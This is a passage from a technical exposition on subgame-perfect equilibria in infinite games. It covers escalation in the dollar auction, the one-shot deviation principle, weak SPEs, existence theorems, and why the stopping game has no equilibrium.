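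That step is unsafe, because the answer depends on where we cut the game. Suppose the rules allow only a fixed number of bids, and the player who makes the last permitted bid wins the object. If b has the last turn, he will use it to bid, so a gives up just before, and working backward we find that a always gives up and b always bids. If a has the last turn, the roles reverse. The infinite game has no last turn, so we cannot choose between these two results in this way.

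Lescanne and Perrinel use this ambiguity to defend the bidders. They consider it rational to follow an SPE. In the middle of the auction, a may expect b to keep bidding forever, in which case she should give up, or to give up from now on, in which case she should bid. Either choice is the first move of an SPE of the subgame she is in. Player b is in the same position at his next turn, so both can bid at every turn, with each bid supported by some SPE.

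Lescanne (2011), in *Rationality and Escalation in Infinite Extensive Games*, defines escalation in terms of subgame-perfect equilibria (SPE). A game has an escalation if it has an infinite play such that, at every history along the play, the subgame starting there has an SPE in which the player to move makes the play's next choice. The SPE may differ from one history to the next.

Endless bidding is therefore not an SPE play. A profile that produces it is not even a Nash equilibrium, since a would rather give up at once and get 0. Endless bidding arises when the players use strategies from different SPEs: a plays her part of the one in which b always gives up, while b plays his part of the one in which a always gives up. Two people who meet in a corridor and step to the same side make a similar mistake. Lescanne therefore suggests communication as a remedy, like the hotline between Washington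 and Moscow.

Some infinite games that players can stop have no such escalation. In an infinite version of the centipede game, Lescanne and Perrinel found only one SPE, in which both players stop at every turn. Each player in that game wants to stop just before the other does, whereas in the dollar auction each wants the other to stop.

Abramsky and Winschel object that the players can see what has happened. In both SPEs of the dollar auction, one player gives up at the first opportunity. Once each has made a bid, "they both know they are not in an SPE", and it is no longer clear why either should expect the other to follow one. Abramsky and Winschel recommend a model that describes the players' beliefs explicitly. Binmore raised the same difficulty about the centipede game. The definition of SPE treats each subgame as a fresh start, so player a may expect player b to give up from now on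 even if b has just bid fifty times in a row. A player who learned from the past would find this harder to expect.

Lescanne (2013), in *A simple case of rationality of escalation*, answers with a game in which players learn nothing from past moves. The players again take turns to stop or continue, but the one who stops gets 0 and the other gets 1, however long they have played. If one player always continues and the other stops at infinitely many turns, the profile is an SPE. The stopping player may choose any infinite set of turns, because delay does not change the payoffs. So however often b has continued, a can still believe that b is following an SPE in which b will stop later, and b can believe the same of a.

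Lescanne conjectured that this game has no other SPEs. The proof is short if endless play is worth less than 0 to both players. Stopping is then better than playing forever, so somebody must eventually stop from every history. If both players ever planned to stop, there would be two successive planned stops by different players, and the one due to stop first could get 1 instead of 0 by waiting for the other. So only one player ever plans to stop. As before, play is endless only if the players follow different equilibria, each waiting for a stop that the other never makes, but now neither can discover the mistake after any finite number of moves. If endless play is worth exactly 0 to both, nobody gains by stopping, and continuing forever is also an SPE.

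## Testing one deviation at a time

Checking directly whether a strategy profile is an SPE takes far too many comparisons. In a ten-move game where two players alternate and have two choices at every turn, the first player moves at 341 histories and so has 2³⁴¹ strategies, while the second moves at 682 histories and has 2⁶⁸². By the one-shot deviation principle, it is enough to check at each of the 1,023 histories whether the player who moves there would gain by changing only that choice. NYU's lecture slides *More On Extensive Form Games* credit the principle to Blackwell, who formulated it in 1965 for dynamic programming, the one-player case.

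### The principle in finite games

Say that a profile s passes the single-step test at a history h if the owner of h cannot get a preferred outcome in the subgame at h by changing only the choice at h. For finite games in which every preference is a strict weak order, the principle is that

s is an SPE exactly when it passes the single-step test at every history.

An SPE passes all the tests, because a single change is a deviation. For the converse, suppose s passes every test but player i has a profitable deviation in the subgame at some history h. Since the game is finite, the deviation changes i's choice at only finitely many histories along the play it leads to, and we may assume it changes nothing elsewhere. Let g be the last of these histories. From g onward, the deviation differs from s only at g, so by the test at g its outcome is no better for i than the one s gives from g. Player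 i can therefore undo the change at g and still have a profitable deviation, with one fewer change. Repeating this removes all the changes, so s itself would have to be an improvement on s, which is impossible.

The tests must include histories that play never reaches. Suppose a single player chooses 0 or 1 twice and gets 1 if both choices are 1, and 0 otherwise. If she plans to choose 0 whatever happens, she can't raise her payoff from the start by changing the plan at only one history, but she can by changing both her first choice and her choice after the history "1". Her plan fails the test at "1", which it never reaches, because switching to 1 there raises her payoff from 0 to 1.

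Taking back a change preserves the gain only because preferences are strict weak orders. NYU's *Problem Set 4* (2003) asks for a finite game in which the principle fails because one player receives pairs of numbers and gains only if both numbers rise. In one such game, the player either ends the game with (1, 1) or continues and chooses between (0, 3) and (2, 2). Suppose the player plans to end the game, and to choose (0, 3) if it continues. Neither change alone raises both numbers, but making both replaces (1, 1) with (2, 2).

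### Infinite games with continuous payoffs

In an infinite game, the same argument shows that if a profile passes every test, no deviation that makes finitely many changes along its play is profitable. The argument doesn't cover a deviation with infinitely many changes, because there is no last change to undo. If payoffs are continuous, however, we can truncate such a deviation after finitely many changes with an arbitrarily small effect on its payoff.

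Suppose s passes every test, but player i gains by such a deviation in the subgame at h. Let p be the play that s induces from h, and let q be the play after the deviation. Then fᵢ(q) = fᵢ(p) + 2ε for some ε > 0.

1. Because fᵢ is continuous, q has a history k, longer than h, such that every play extending k pays i at least fᵢ(q) − ε.
2. Let i deviate as before up to k and then return to sᵢ. The resulting play extends k, so it pays i at least fᵢ(p) + ε.
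3. This shortened deviation is profitable and has finitely many changes, which is a contradiction.

Only step 1 uses continuity, and it uses only half of it. The payoff of q must not lie far above the payoffs of all the plays that follow q for a long time. A payoff function with this property is lower semicontinuous: whenever plays q₀, q₁, q₂, … converge to q,

fᵢ(q) ≤ lim inf fᵢ(qₙ).

Brihaye, Bruyère and colleagues (2015), in *Weak Subgame Perfect Equilibria and their Application to Quantitative Reachability*, prove the principle under this weaker assumption. The principle therefore holds even when payoffs drop in the limit, although such drops can leave a game without a Nash equilibrium. In the n/(n+1) game the payoff only drops, so the single-step tests are reliable. That game has no equilibrium, so every strategy fails at least one test.

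Discounted sums are continuous, so the principle covers most infinite games in economics. It also covers the games Brihaye and colleagues mainly study, in which each player wants to reach a target in as few steps as possible. Replacing a cost of n steps with n/(n+1), and the cost of never arriving with 1, makes the costs continuous without changing any player's ranking of outcomes.

Economists often assume a stronger condition, Fudenberg and Levine's continuity at infinity. It requires that for every ε > 0 there is a number N such that any two plays with the same first N choices have payoffs within ε of each other. *Dynamic Programming for Pure-Strategy Subgame Perfection in an Arbitrary Game* (2023) points out that this is more than the principle needs, because it also excludes drops and is uniform, with one N for all plays.

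*Does Backwards Induction Imply Subgame Perfection?* (Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, 2015) extends the principle to players who rank outcomes without numerical payoffs, and to games with infinitely many players or choices. It also shows that continuity is unnecessary if each player moves only finitely often, because every deviation then has a last change and the proof for finite games still works.

### Where the principle fails

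In the stopping game, let a always stop and b always continue. From any history at which nobody has stopped, the outcome is y. If a continues once, b continues too and she stops at her next turn, so the outcome is still y. If b stops, he gets z, which he ranks below y in both versions of the game, so the profile passes every single-step test in both. But it is not even a Nash equilibrium, because b never stops and a can therefore get x, her favourite outcome, by continuing forever.

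Postponing the stop by any finite number of turns leaves a's payoff at −1, but never stopping raises it to 0. Lower semicontinuity rules out this jump in the limit.

The failure can occur with only one player. In an example from the NYU slides, a player chooses between two actions forever and gets 1 if she takes the first action infinitely often, and 0 otherwise. If she always takes the second action, she gets 0, and changing any finite number of those choices still gives her 0.

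Finite deviations can even lower a player's payoff when deviating forever is best. In a game from Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue, and both always receive the same payoff. Stopping at turn w pays (−1)ʷ/w, and never stopping pays 1. Suppose the first player always continues and the second always stops, so that both get 1/2. If the second player waits until her next turn to stop, both get 1/4, and each further delay lowers their payoff, but if she never stops, both get 1.

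Abramsky and Winschel nevertheless prove a one-deviation principle without assuming continuity. They can do so because they define an SPE as a profile that passes the single-step tests and ends the game from every history. By that definition, "a always stops, b always continues" would be an SPE of the stopping game. Their definition causes no problem in the dollar auction. Endless bidding is the worst result for both players there, so no payoff jumps up in the limit and the ordinary principle applies.

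### Weak and very weak SPE

Brihaye and colleagues defined solution concepts based on the single-step tests. A profile is a weak SPE if, in every subgame, no player can gain by changing finitely many choices. It is a very weak SPE if it passes every single-step test, meaning that in every subgame, no player can gain by changing only the choice at the first history of that subgame.

An SPE satisfies both definitions, and a profile that satisfies the first also satisfies the second, since one change is a finite number of changes. The two definitions are equivalent when preferences are strict weak orders, because we can take back a finite list of changes one at a time, starting from the last, as in a finite game. This argument works only because the definition covers every subgame. If we checked only from the start of the game, we would miss the player who needed to change two choices from 0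 to 1, since that player could not gain by changing just one of them.

The stopping game separates these concepts from Nash equilibrium in both directions:

| Profile | Outcome | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a always stops, b always continues | y | weak SPE, not Nash | weak SPE, not Nash |
| Both always stop | y | Nash, not weak SPE | Nash, not weak SPE |
| Both always continue | x | neither | SPE |

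The second row depends on b's empty threat to stop. If b changes only that choice and continues, a stops next and b gets y instead of z. So a weak SPE still excludes threats of this kind.

In version 1, the weak SPEs are exactly the profiles in which b never stops and a plans to stop at infinitely many of her turns. If nobody were going to stop after some history, b could gain by stopping once, since he prefers z to x. When it is a's turn, b is never the next to stop, because a would stop just before him to get y. So whenever b continues, a is the next to stop and b gets his favourite outcome, which is why he never wants to stop. Brihaye and colleagues find the matching set of plays by repeatedly deleting plays that some player could improve on. In each of these weak SPEs, a would do better to continue forever, so version 1 has no SPE. Version 2 has the same weak SPEs plus one in which neither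 player ever stops, which is also an SPE.

### When a weak SPE exists

Bruyère, Le Roux and colleagues (2016), in *On the existence of weak subgame perfect equilibria*, assume that each player's preference is transitive and that no outcome is preferred to itself. They prove that a weak SPE exists in each of two cases:

- the outcome function takes only finitely many values;
- the players move along the edges of a finite graph, and the outcome is prefix-independent, meaning that it stays the same if we delete any finite beginning of the play.

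The first case allows any number of players and choices. The second allows infinitely many outcomes and includes mean-payoff games, in which each player's payoff is the long-run average of the rewards along the play.

The proof of the first case uses dense outcomes. An outcome o is dense after a history h if every history extending h can still lead to o. The players can then follow a play with outcome o from each of these histories. A single deviation leads to another history from which they reach o, so nobody gains. By the Baire category theorem, every history has an extension after which some outcome is dense. Bruyère and colleagues cut the game tree at such extensions and treat them as leaves with those outcomes.

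In the remaining tree, they label each history with the set of leaf outcomes it can still lead to, and then delete outcomes in two ways:

- They delete o at a history if its owner can move to a history where every remaining outcome is better for that owner.
- They delete o wherever no path to a leaf with outcome o still carries the label o all the way.

The hard part is proving that no label ever becomes empty. The players then follow a path to a surviving outcome. If a player leaves the path, they all switch to a surviving outcome that is no better for that player. Such an outcome exists, because otherwise the first rule would have deleted the original outcome.

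In the stopping game, each history at which nobody has stopped starts with the label {y, z}. At a's turns we delete z, since she can stop and get y. At b's turns we then delete z as well, since continuing leads only to y. The outcome x never appears, because no leaf has it.

Strategies in a weak SPE sometimes need memory. In a game adapted from a family by Bruyère and colleagues, three players take turns in a ring, and each can stop the game or continue. Each player ranks the outcomes from worst to best: nobody stops, the previous player stops, the player stops, the next player stops. In every weak SPE, the players plan a stop at every second turn. With three players, this means each one alternates between planning to stop and planning to continue. A strategy that depends only on whose turn it is cannot alternate this way.

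With infinitely many outcomes, a weak SPE may not exist. Bruyère and colleagues give a game with players 0, 1, 2, and so on, each of whom has one turn to stop or pass. If player i stops, everyone before i gets 2, and i and everyone after get 1. If nobody stops, everyone gets 0. In a weak SPE, somebody would have to stop eventually after every history, since otherwise the next player could stop and get 1 instead of 0. But any player who plans to stop could pass instead and get 2 when a later player stops. The game therefore has no weak SPE, and so no SPE either. It does have a Nash equilibrium, in which player 0 stops and everyone else plans to pass.

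Conversely, a game can have a weak SPE and no Nash equilibrium. Mycielski's undetermined game is an example, since the existence theorem for weak SPEs does not assume determinacy. Both outcomes are dense from the start in this game, so a wins in one weak SPE and b wins in another.

### What ignoring endless deviations gives up

If payoffs are lower semicontinuous or each player moves only finitely often, every weak SPE is an SPE. Otherwise, justifying the use of weak SPEs requires a reason to think that players will not deviate infinitely often.

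Bruyère and colleagues suggest an outside enforcer who punishes each deviation with a small fixed probability. If that probability is 1%, a player who deviates 1,000 times has about 1 chance in 23,000 of escaping punishment, and one who deviates forever is certain to be punished. They compare this to BitTorrent, the file-sharing protocol, which temporarily denies bandwidth to users who break its rules. The enforcer must know what the strategy profile prescribes, and the penalty must outweigh the gain from deviating forever.

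Without an enforcer, the case for stopping at once is weaker in the stopping game than in Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger's game. If b always continues, a risks nothing by trying to continue forever, since she can still get y whenever she gives up. In Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger's game, the second player gets less than 1/2 if she starts to wait and later gives up, so she has some reason to stop at once if she doubts her own persistence.

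Brice says that researchers have sometimes preferred weak SPEs mainly because they always exist in prefix-independent games, where SPEs may not. But in many of these games, requiring a weak SPE rules out no outcomes. Bruyère and colleagues show that in a prefix-independent game where every position can be reached from every other, every outcome that some play produces, even one that all the players rank last, is also the outcome of a weak SPE.

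In practice, a weak SPE can violate a liveness requirement. Suppose a server's payoff is 1 if it answers infinitely many requests and 0 otherwise. Never answering is a weak SPE, because answering any finite number of requests would still leave the server's payoff at 0.

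## Games that have a subgame-perfect equilibrium

Version 1 of the stopping game has no SPE, but it acquires one if we cut it off after three turns. Let a, then b, then a again have one chance each to stop, and let the outcome be x if all three turns pass without a stop. Backward induction, the method of Kuhn's 1953 paper, solves this game from the end:

1. At her second turn, a chooses between y and x. She prefers x, so she would continue.
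2. At his only turn, b therefore gets x by continuing and z by stopping. In version 1 he prefers z, so he would stop.
3. At her first turn, a gets y by stopping and z by continuing, so she stops.

The outcome is y. In version 2, b ranks z last, so he continues at step 2, a continues at step 3, and the outcome is x.

At every history, the player who moves there chooses the best outcome available given the later choices, so no player can gain by changing a single choice. In a finite game with ranked outcomes, the resulting profile is therefore an SPE. Brice traces this reasoning to Zermelo's paper on chess, while Escardó and Oliva, in *Computing Nash Equilibria of Unbounded Games*, say it first appeared in von Neumann and Morgenstern's book.

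### Acyclic preferences

Kuhn's players had numerical payoffs. More generally, acyclic preferences are exactly those for which every finite game has a Nash equilibrium. Le Roux proved in a 2007 paper, followed by a 2009 version titled *Acyclic Preferences and Existence of Sequential Nash Equilibria*, that they are also exactly those for which every finite game has an SPE. So preferences that guarantee a Nash equilibrium in finite games also guarantee an SPE, but version 1 shows that this is not true in infinite games.

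The hard part of the proof is deriving an SPE from acyclic preferences, because backward induction alone may fail, as it did for the benevolent player. Krieger noticed this problem in 2003 for games whose payoffs are lists of numbers. He showed that those games still have Nash equilibria, apparently using probabilities and Nash's theorem for strategic games.

Le Roux's proof uses no probabilities. A finite game has finitely many outcomes, and for each player, at least one of them has nothing preferred to it. Otherwise we could keep moving to a preferred outcome until one repeated, which would be a cycle. We put that outcome at the top of a list, remove it, and repeat with the rest. The list is a linear order that contains all of the player's original preferences. Backward induction with these linear orders gives an SPE. As in the transfer theorem, it is also an equilibrium for the original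 preferences.

### Games that always end but have no longest play

In some games every play ends, but plays can be arbitrarily long. Apt and Simon (2021), in *Well-Founded Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, call a game well-founded if its tree has no infinite path. In one of their examples, a bargaining game, player 1 first names a whole number k ≥ 2, claiming the share 1 − 1/k of some good. While k is above 2, player 2 can either end the talks, leaving both with nothing, or ask for a better offer, in which case player 1 must lower k by one. When k is 2, player 2 can accept half or refuse, and refusing leaves both with nothing.

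The opening move has infinitely many options. By König's lemma, an infinite tree with no infinite path must have a node with infinitely many branches.

Apt and Simon use induction on the rank of the game tree, because the bargaining game has no latest move from which backward induction could start. A game that is already over has rank 0. The rank of any other game is the smallest ordinal greater than the ranks of all the subgames that one move can lead to. In the bargaining game, every choice of k leads to a subgame of finite rank, and the whole game has rank ω, the first infinite ordinal.

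By their theorem, a strategy profile in a well-founded game is an SPE exactly when it consists of an SPE in each subgame that follows a first move, and a first move that gives the first player the best of the resulting payoffs. Building an SPE this way can fail only if some position in the tree has no best move. So a well-founded game has an SPE if it has finitely many outcomes, or more generally if no player's set of possible payoffs contains an infinite ascending chain. In the bargaining game, player 2 keeps asking and finally accepts half, whatever k was. Player 1 can therefore open with any k, and every SPE ends in an equal split.

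Even in a game with only two moves, a player may have no best move. In the ultimatum game, player 1 claims an amount x between 0 and 100, and player 2 either accepts the remaining 100 − x or refuses, which leaves both with nothing. In an SPE, player 2 accepts every claim below 100. A claim of exactly 100 gives player 2 nothing either way. If player 2 would refuse it, player 1 has no best claim, because player 1 could always claim slightly more and still be accepted. In the only SPE, player 2 accepts every claim and player 1 claims 100. If the rules forbid claims of exactly 0 and 100, the game has no SPE, but it still has Nash equilibria, such as the one in which player 1 claims 60 and player 2 refuses anything higher.

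In a finite game, backward induction works however players break ties, but in the ultimatum game, whether an equilibrium exists depends on how player 2 breaks one tie.

Escardó and Oliva express backward induction as a formula and extend it to well-founded games. They start from selection functions. A selection function takes a function that assigns a payoff to each available move, and returns a move with the highest payoff. Suppose one player chooses x, another then chooses y, and their selection functions are ε and δ. Write q₁(x, y) and q₂(x, y) for their payoffs. Then

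- r(x) = δ(y ↦ q₂(x, y)) is the second player's reply to x;
- x* = ε(x ↦ q₁(x, r(x))) is the first player's move, given those replies.

The play is (x*, r(x*)). Escardó and Oliva combine the two selection functions into one that returns this pair. They can then combine this function with a third, and so on. They prove that repeating this without a fixed limit yields an SPE of any well-founded game if the maxima exist.

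A game about two identical cakes illustrates the finite case. Jeremy cuts the first cake in two, and f is the size of the smaller piece. Marie decides which of them picks first from it. Jeremy then cuts the second cake, and whoever picked second from the first cake picks first from this one.

- If Marie picks first from the first cake, Jeremy will pick first from the second. He cuts off a vanishingly small piece and keeps essentially the whole cake, so Marie ends up with 1 − f.
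- If Jeremy picks first from the first cake, he cuts the second in half, and Marie ends up with f + 1/2.
- Marie therefore picks first when f is at most 1/4.
- Jeremy gets 1 + f when f is at most 1/4, and 3/2 − f otherwise. He cuts the first cake at f = 1/4 and ends up with 5/4 cakes, leaving 3/4 for Marie.

Marie is indifferent at f = 1/4, but this tie is harmless, because Jeremy gets 5/4 whichever way she breaks it.

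### Continuous payoffs

*Subgame-perfect equilibria of finite- and infinite-horizon games* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1983) proved the classic theorem for games with infinite plays, that a game with finitely many players, finitely many choices and continuous payoffs has an SPE. The paper assumed continuity at infinity, but every continuous payoff function has that property when the set of choices is finite.

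Le Roux and Pauly prove the theorem for countably many players. The plan is to cut the game after n moves, solve the shortened game by backward induction, let n grow, and then show that the solutions have a limit and that the limit is an SPE.

For example, suppose each player earns a reward between 0 and 1 at every move, and a player's payoff is the sum of their rewards with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Dropping all rewards after the tenth move changes each payoff by at most 1/2¹¹ + 1/2¹² + … = 1/1024.

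1. *Games settled after finitely many moves are dense.* Let game n have the same rules as the original, but compute the payoffs as if every choice after the first n were some fixed choice c. Because payoffs are continuous and C is finite, the payoffs of any given player in game n come as close as we like to the original ones, for all plays at once, as n grows.
2. *Each of these games has an SPE.* Only the first n moves matter in game n, so backward induction gives an SPE, which we call sₙ. Even with infinitely many players, only finitely many of them have a choice that matters.
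3. *Profiles form a compact space.* List all the histories as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on. Since C is finite, infinitely many of the profiles sₙ make the same choice at h₀. Infinitely many of those make the same choice at h₁, and so on. These choices define a profile s. For any finite set of histories, infinitely many of the sₙ agree with s on the whole set.
4. *Strict improvement is an open condition.* Suppose s is not an SPE. Then at some history h, some player i can switch to a strategy t and gain δ > 0. Let p be the play that s induces from h, and let q be the play after the switch. By continuity, there is an m such that the first m moves of p and q fix player i's payoffs to within δ/5. Those moves depend on the choices of s at only finitely many histories.
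5. *The equilibria survive the limit.* Pick a large n for which sₙ agrees with s at those histories and player i's payoffs in game n are within δ/5 of the original ones. From h, sₙ follows p for m moves, and switching to t makes the play follow q for m moves. Player i's gain in game n is at least δ minus four errors of δ/5, which is positive. But sₙ is an SPE of game n, so this is a contradiction.

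An objection to s concerns one player, one history and finitely many choices, so the proof works for countably many players, and the same n need not work for all of them. Le Roux and Pauly want this generality because new agents may join an open system later, and a theorem for finitely many players might require fixing a limit on their number in advance.

Their own version of the argument is more abstract. It concerns any class of strategic-form games with compact strategy spaces and open preferences, and shows that if a dense subclass always has Nash equilibria, so does the whole class. They apply this to the preferences of the last section but one, under which a player prefers a profile if it is better from some history, and whose Nash equilibria are the SPEs. Those preferences may contain cycles, but the theorem does not assume that they are acyclic. (The printed proof at one point describes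 the games with an equilibrium as an open set. The games without one form the open set, and the rest of the proof uses this.)

*On (Subgame Perfect) Secure Equilibrium in Quantitative Reachability Games* (2012) gives the same argument for games where each player wants to reach a target in as few steps as possible. It cuts the game at every depth n, applies Kuhn's theorem, and uses König's lemma to find the limit.

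Solving a cut game can also give an approximate SPE of the original. In the discounted example, suppose the players follow an SPE of the ten-move game without the later rewards, then play arbitrarily. Dropping those rewards lowers each payoff by between 0 and 1/1024, so no deviation in any subgame of the original gains more than 1/1024.

### What continuity does in the stopping game

The payoffs in version 1 become continuous if they shrink with time. Let every "continue" halve all the payoffs still to come, and let endless play pay 0 as before. By the theorem, the game now has an SPE. One is σ, in which both players always stop. Measured in the units that apply at the current turn:

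- a gets −1 by stopping. If she continues, b stops and she gets half of −2, which is also −1.
- b gets 1 by stopping. If he continues, a stops and he gets half of 2, which is also 1.

Neither player gains by waiting, so b's threat to stop is now credible. In the original game, b would rather wait for a to stop, because he loses nothing by the delay.

Suppose version 1, without shrinking payoffs, is cut off after n turns, and the outcome is x if nobody has stopped by then. The last few turns go as in the three-turn game. Before that, b always continues because a will stop later and give him y, while a is indifferent between stopping now and later. If a stops whenever she is indifferent, then in the solution she always stops and b always continues, except possibly at each player's last turn.

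As n grows, these exceptions occur later and later in the game. In the limit, a always stops and b always continues. This profile passes every single-step test but is not even a Nash equilibrium, because a can gain by never stopping, which gives her x. She could not profit this way in the cut game, because b would stop at his last turn, but in the limit he has no last turn. If a instead continues whenever she is indifferent, both players always continue in the limit, and b can gain by stopping.

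Step 1 of the proof fails here. No matter how long the players have continued, b may still get 0, 1 or 2, so the payoffs of the cut games do not approach the original payoffs.

### Chance, simultaneous moves and infinite sets of choices

Le Roux and Pauly's proof also covers games with chance moves, if the players maximize expected payoffs, and games in which several players move at once and may randomize. For games with simultaneous moves, one solves the cut games by applying Nash's theorem at each stage instead of finding a single player's best choice.

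Existence is harder to prove when players choose from infinite sets. He and Sun (2020) note that agents in many economic models choose from a continuum, as when a firm sets a price. The compactness proof does not carry over directly, because a small change in one choice leads to a different history, where another player's strategy may prescribe an entirely different action. In the ultimatum game, suppose player 2 accepts every claim below 100 and refuses 100. Player 1 then gets 99.99 by claiming 99.99 and nothing by claiming 100, although the payoffs are continuous in the claim for a fixed response by player 2.

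*Equilibrium existence for large perfect information games* (Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, 2016) proves that subgame-perfect equilibria exist for continuous preferences in a setting that allows infinitely long plays and infinite sets of choices. The proof uses the topology of the space of outcomes and an algorithm that works the same way whether or not the game has a last move. Continuity alone is not enough, because a player who names a whole number n and receives n/(n+1) has a continuous payoff but no best choice.

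### Antagonistic games

Continuity is unnecessary if two players have exactly opposed interests and there are only finitely many outcomes. In an antagonistic game, whatever hurts one player helps the other, so a player who can punish an opponent also wants to, which makes the threat credible.

Le Roux and Pauly prove that an antagonistic game has an SPE if it has finitely many outcomes, the preferences are linear, and the set of plays leading to each outcome is Borel or quasi-Borel. The determinacy argument used earlier for Nash equilibria shows that every history h has an outcome m(h) such that a can ensure m(h) or an outcome a likes better, and b can ensure m(h) or an outcome a likes less. However, the strategies that ensure this may differ between histories, and an SPE requires a single strategy for each player that is optimal after every history.

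The construction of such a strategy for player a starts with any strategy and replaces it only where it fails to secure her best guarantee. This follows the transfer theorem, except that the construction goes through all her histories in order of length instead of following one play. Her choice at any given history changes only finitely often, so the process has a limit.

Consider any play consistent with the limit strategy from an arbitrary history h. Along this play, we replaced her strategy only when her best guarantee had become strictly smaller since the previous replacement, which can happen only finitely often because there are finitely many outcomes. After the last replacement, she follows a single strategy that secures her best guarantee at that point, and this guarantee is contained in her best guarantee at h. The limit strategy is therefore optimal at every history.

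If both players use strategies of this kind, the outcome from each history h is m(h) and neither can improve on it alone, so the profile is an SPE. *Borel Games with Lower-Semi-Continuous Payoffs* (Mashiah-Yaakovi and Solan, 2018) states the corresponding result for numerical payoffs: in a zero-sum game with bounded, discrete and Borel-measurable payoffs, both players have strategies that are optimal in every subgame.

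Chess has an SPE even without the rules that stop a game from going on forever. It has three outcomes, and if endless play counts as a draw, as in Zermelo's paper, the set of plays leading to each outcome is Borel. All its SPEs have the same outcome, because each player can hold the other to the value of m(h) at the start of the game.

The stopping game becomes antagonistic if we keep a's ranking and reverse it for b, so that b prefers z to y and y to x. Then b stops at every turn because he likes z best, and a stops at her first turn to avoid z. The profile σ is an SPE of this game, although it is not one in version 1 or version 2.

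With infinitely many outcomes, even an antagonistic game may have no equilibrium. For example, if we give the player in the n/(n+1) game an opponent with the reverse preference and no influence on the outcome, the player still has no best time to stop. Le Roux and Pauly prove a second theorem for such games, assuming finitely many choices, strict weak orders and the usual determinacy. The theorem adds a limit condition on guarantees: if a player can secure better and better guarantees along a play by changing strategies, the outcome of that play must belong to all of those guarantees.

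### Players who only win or lose

Ummels proved in 2005 that a game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium if each player has a separate Borel winning set and wins if the play lies in it. The theorem drops the assumption that the players' interests are opposed, so several players may win the same play, or none may.

The theorem allows discontinuous payoffs, but each player can distinguish only two kinds of outcome, a win and a loss, whereas players a and b in version 1 each distinguish three. Brice credits Ummels and Grädel with the existence result for ω-regular objectives, which are winning conditions that finite automata can describe, such as "the server answers every request".

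Mashiah-Yaakovi and Solan outline the proof, which works in rounds. For each player i, let Xᵢ be the set of histories from which i can force a win against all the other players together. By the construction for antagonistic games, player i has a single strategy that wins from every history in Xᵢ. The first round deletes every choice except the one in this strategy at each history in Xᵢ that i owns.

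The deletions may let other players force a win, because they can now rely on what player i will do. So we find the sets Xᵢ again in the smaller game, delete more choices, and repeat until nothing changes. This may take infinitely many rounds, which we can number with ordinals.

For example, suppose the players have the same moves as in the stopping game, but a wins if b is the first to stop, and b wins if anybody stops. At first a cannot force a win, since b might never stop. Player b can force a win by stopping at every turn, so we delete his option to continue. Now a can force a win by continuing, so we delete her option to stop. This leaves τ, in which a always continues and b always stops. Both players win, and τ is an SPE of this game.

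In general, more than one choice may remain at some histories when the deletions end. Two facts then hold for every player i:

- From any history in Xᵢ, player i wins every play that uses only the remaining choices.
- At any history outside Xᵢ that i owns, all of i's original choices remain, and none of them leads into Xᵢ.

All players follow a plan that uses only the remaining choices. If player i departs from it, the others switch to a joint strategy that, from every history outside Xᵢ, prevents i from winning. Such a strategy exists by determinacy, and it also uses only the remaining choices.

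To see that this is an SPE, suppose that player i loses the play that follows an arbitrary history. By the first fact, the play never enters Xᵢ. If i departs from the plan, the game is still outside Xᵢ by the second fact, so the others can prevent i from winning, and i gains nothing by departing.

The same reasoning applies to the players who carry out a punishment. If a punisher can force a win from some history, the only choice left at that history is the one from the winning strategy, so punishing another player never requires giving up the win. If a punisher is losing and refuses to take part, the others punish that player instead.

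## Games that have none, and the preferences responsible

Once players distinguish three outcomes instead of just wins and losses, even a very simple game may have no SPE. The standard example is version 1 of the stopping game, in which player a ranks the outcomes z, y, x from worst to best and player b ranks them x, z, y.

### Why version 1 has no SPE

Le Roux and Pauly argue by contradiction. Suppose that s is an SPE, and call a history live if nobody has stopped yet.

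1. *No live history leads to x.* If both players continued forever from some live history, b could stop at his next turn and get z, which he prefers to x. So from every live history, somebody eventually stops.
2. *Player a stops just before any stop by b.* Suppose b would stop at some live history. On the turn before, a gets z if she continues and y if she stops. She prefers y, so she stops.
3. *Whenever it is a's turn at a live history, the outcome is y.* By step 1, somebody eventually stops. The first to do so cannot be b, because by step 2 a would have stopped one turn earlier.
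4. *Player b never stops.* If he continues at a live history, it is a's turn, and by step 3 he gets y, which he prefers to z.
5. *Player a would rather never stop.* Since b never stops, she can get x by always continuing. She prefers x to the y that s gives her, so s is not even a Nash equilibrium, which is a contradiction.

Version 2 escapes the contradiction at step 1. There b prefers x to z, so he has no reason to end an endless play.

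Step 1 uses the fact that b prefers z to x, step 2 that a prefers y to z, step 4 that b prefers y to z, and step 5 that a prefers x to y. These four comparisons are exactly the forbidden pattern, so the same proof works whenever two players' preferences over three outcomes match it.

The first four steps use only changes to a single choice, so they also apply to weak SPEs and lead to the profiles found earlier, in which b never stops and a plans to stop infinitely often. Only step 5 requires a deviation at infinitely many histories. Version 1 still has Nash equilibria because b can threaten to stop. The next section covers approximate equilibria and randomised strategies.

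The game tree can be represented by a small graph. Bruyère and colleagues describe a game with the same preferences on four positions. The players pass a token back and forth between two of them, and each player can instead send it to a final position of their own, where it stays forever. The outcome depends only on which final position the token reaches, if any. So even a prefix-independent game on a finite graph may have no SPE.

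Nor does it help if payoffs never drop in the limit, a condition that guarantees a Nash equilibrium when there are finitely many choices. In another example from Le Roux and Pauly, the players again take turns to stop or continue:

- if a stops at her n-th turn, both get 1/2ⁿ;
- if b stops at his n-th turn, a gets 0 and b gets 1/2ⁿ⁺²;
- if nobody ever stops, a gets 2 and b gets 0.

Player b's payoff is continuous here, and a's payoff only jumps up in the limit. In an SPE, play cannot go on forever from any history where nobody has stopped, because b would gain by stopping. Since somebody will stop, a does best to stop at once, because her payoff for stopping halves with each delay and she gets nothing if b stops. Player b therefore always continues, because he gets twice as much if a stops next as he would by stopping himself. But then a can get 2 by never stopping, so the game has no SPE.

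### The six rankings b could have

In the forbidden pattern, a's best outcome is b's worst, and both rank the other two outcomes in the same order. Two players show the pattern on three outcomes exactly when moving the top outcome of one player's ranking to the bottom gives the other's ranking.

Keep a's ranking z, y, x and let b have each of the six possible rankings in turn:

| b's ranking, worst to best | Comparison with a's ranking | SPE outcomes of the stopping game |
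|---|---|---|
| z, y, x | the same | x |
| z, x, y (version 2) | both rank z last, opposed on x and y | x |
| y, z, x | both rank x first, opposed on y and z | x and y |
| x, y, z | exactly opposed | y |
| x, z, y (version 1) | forbidden pattern | none |
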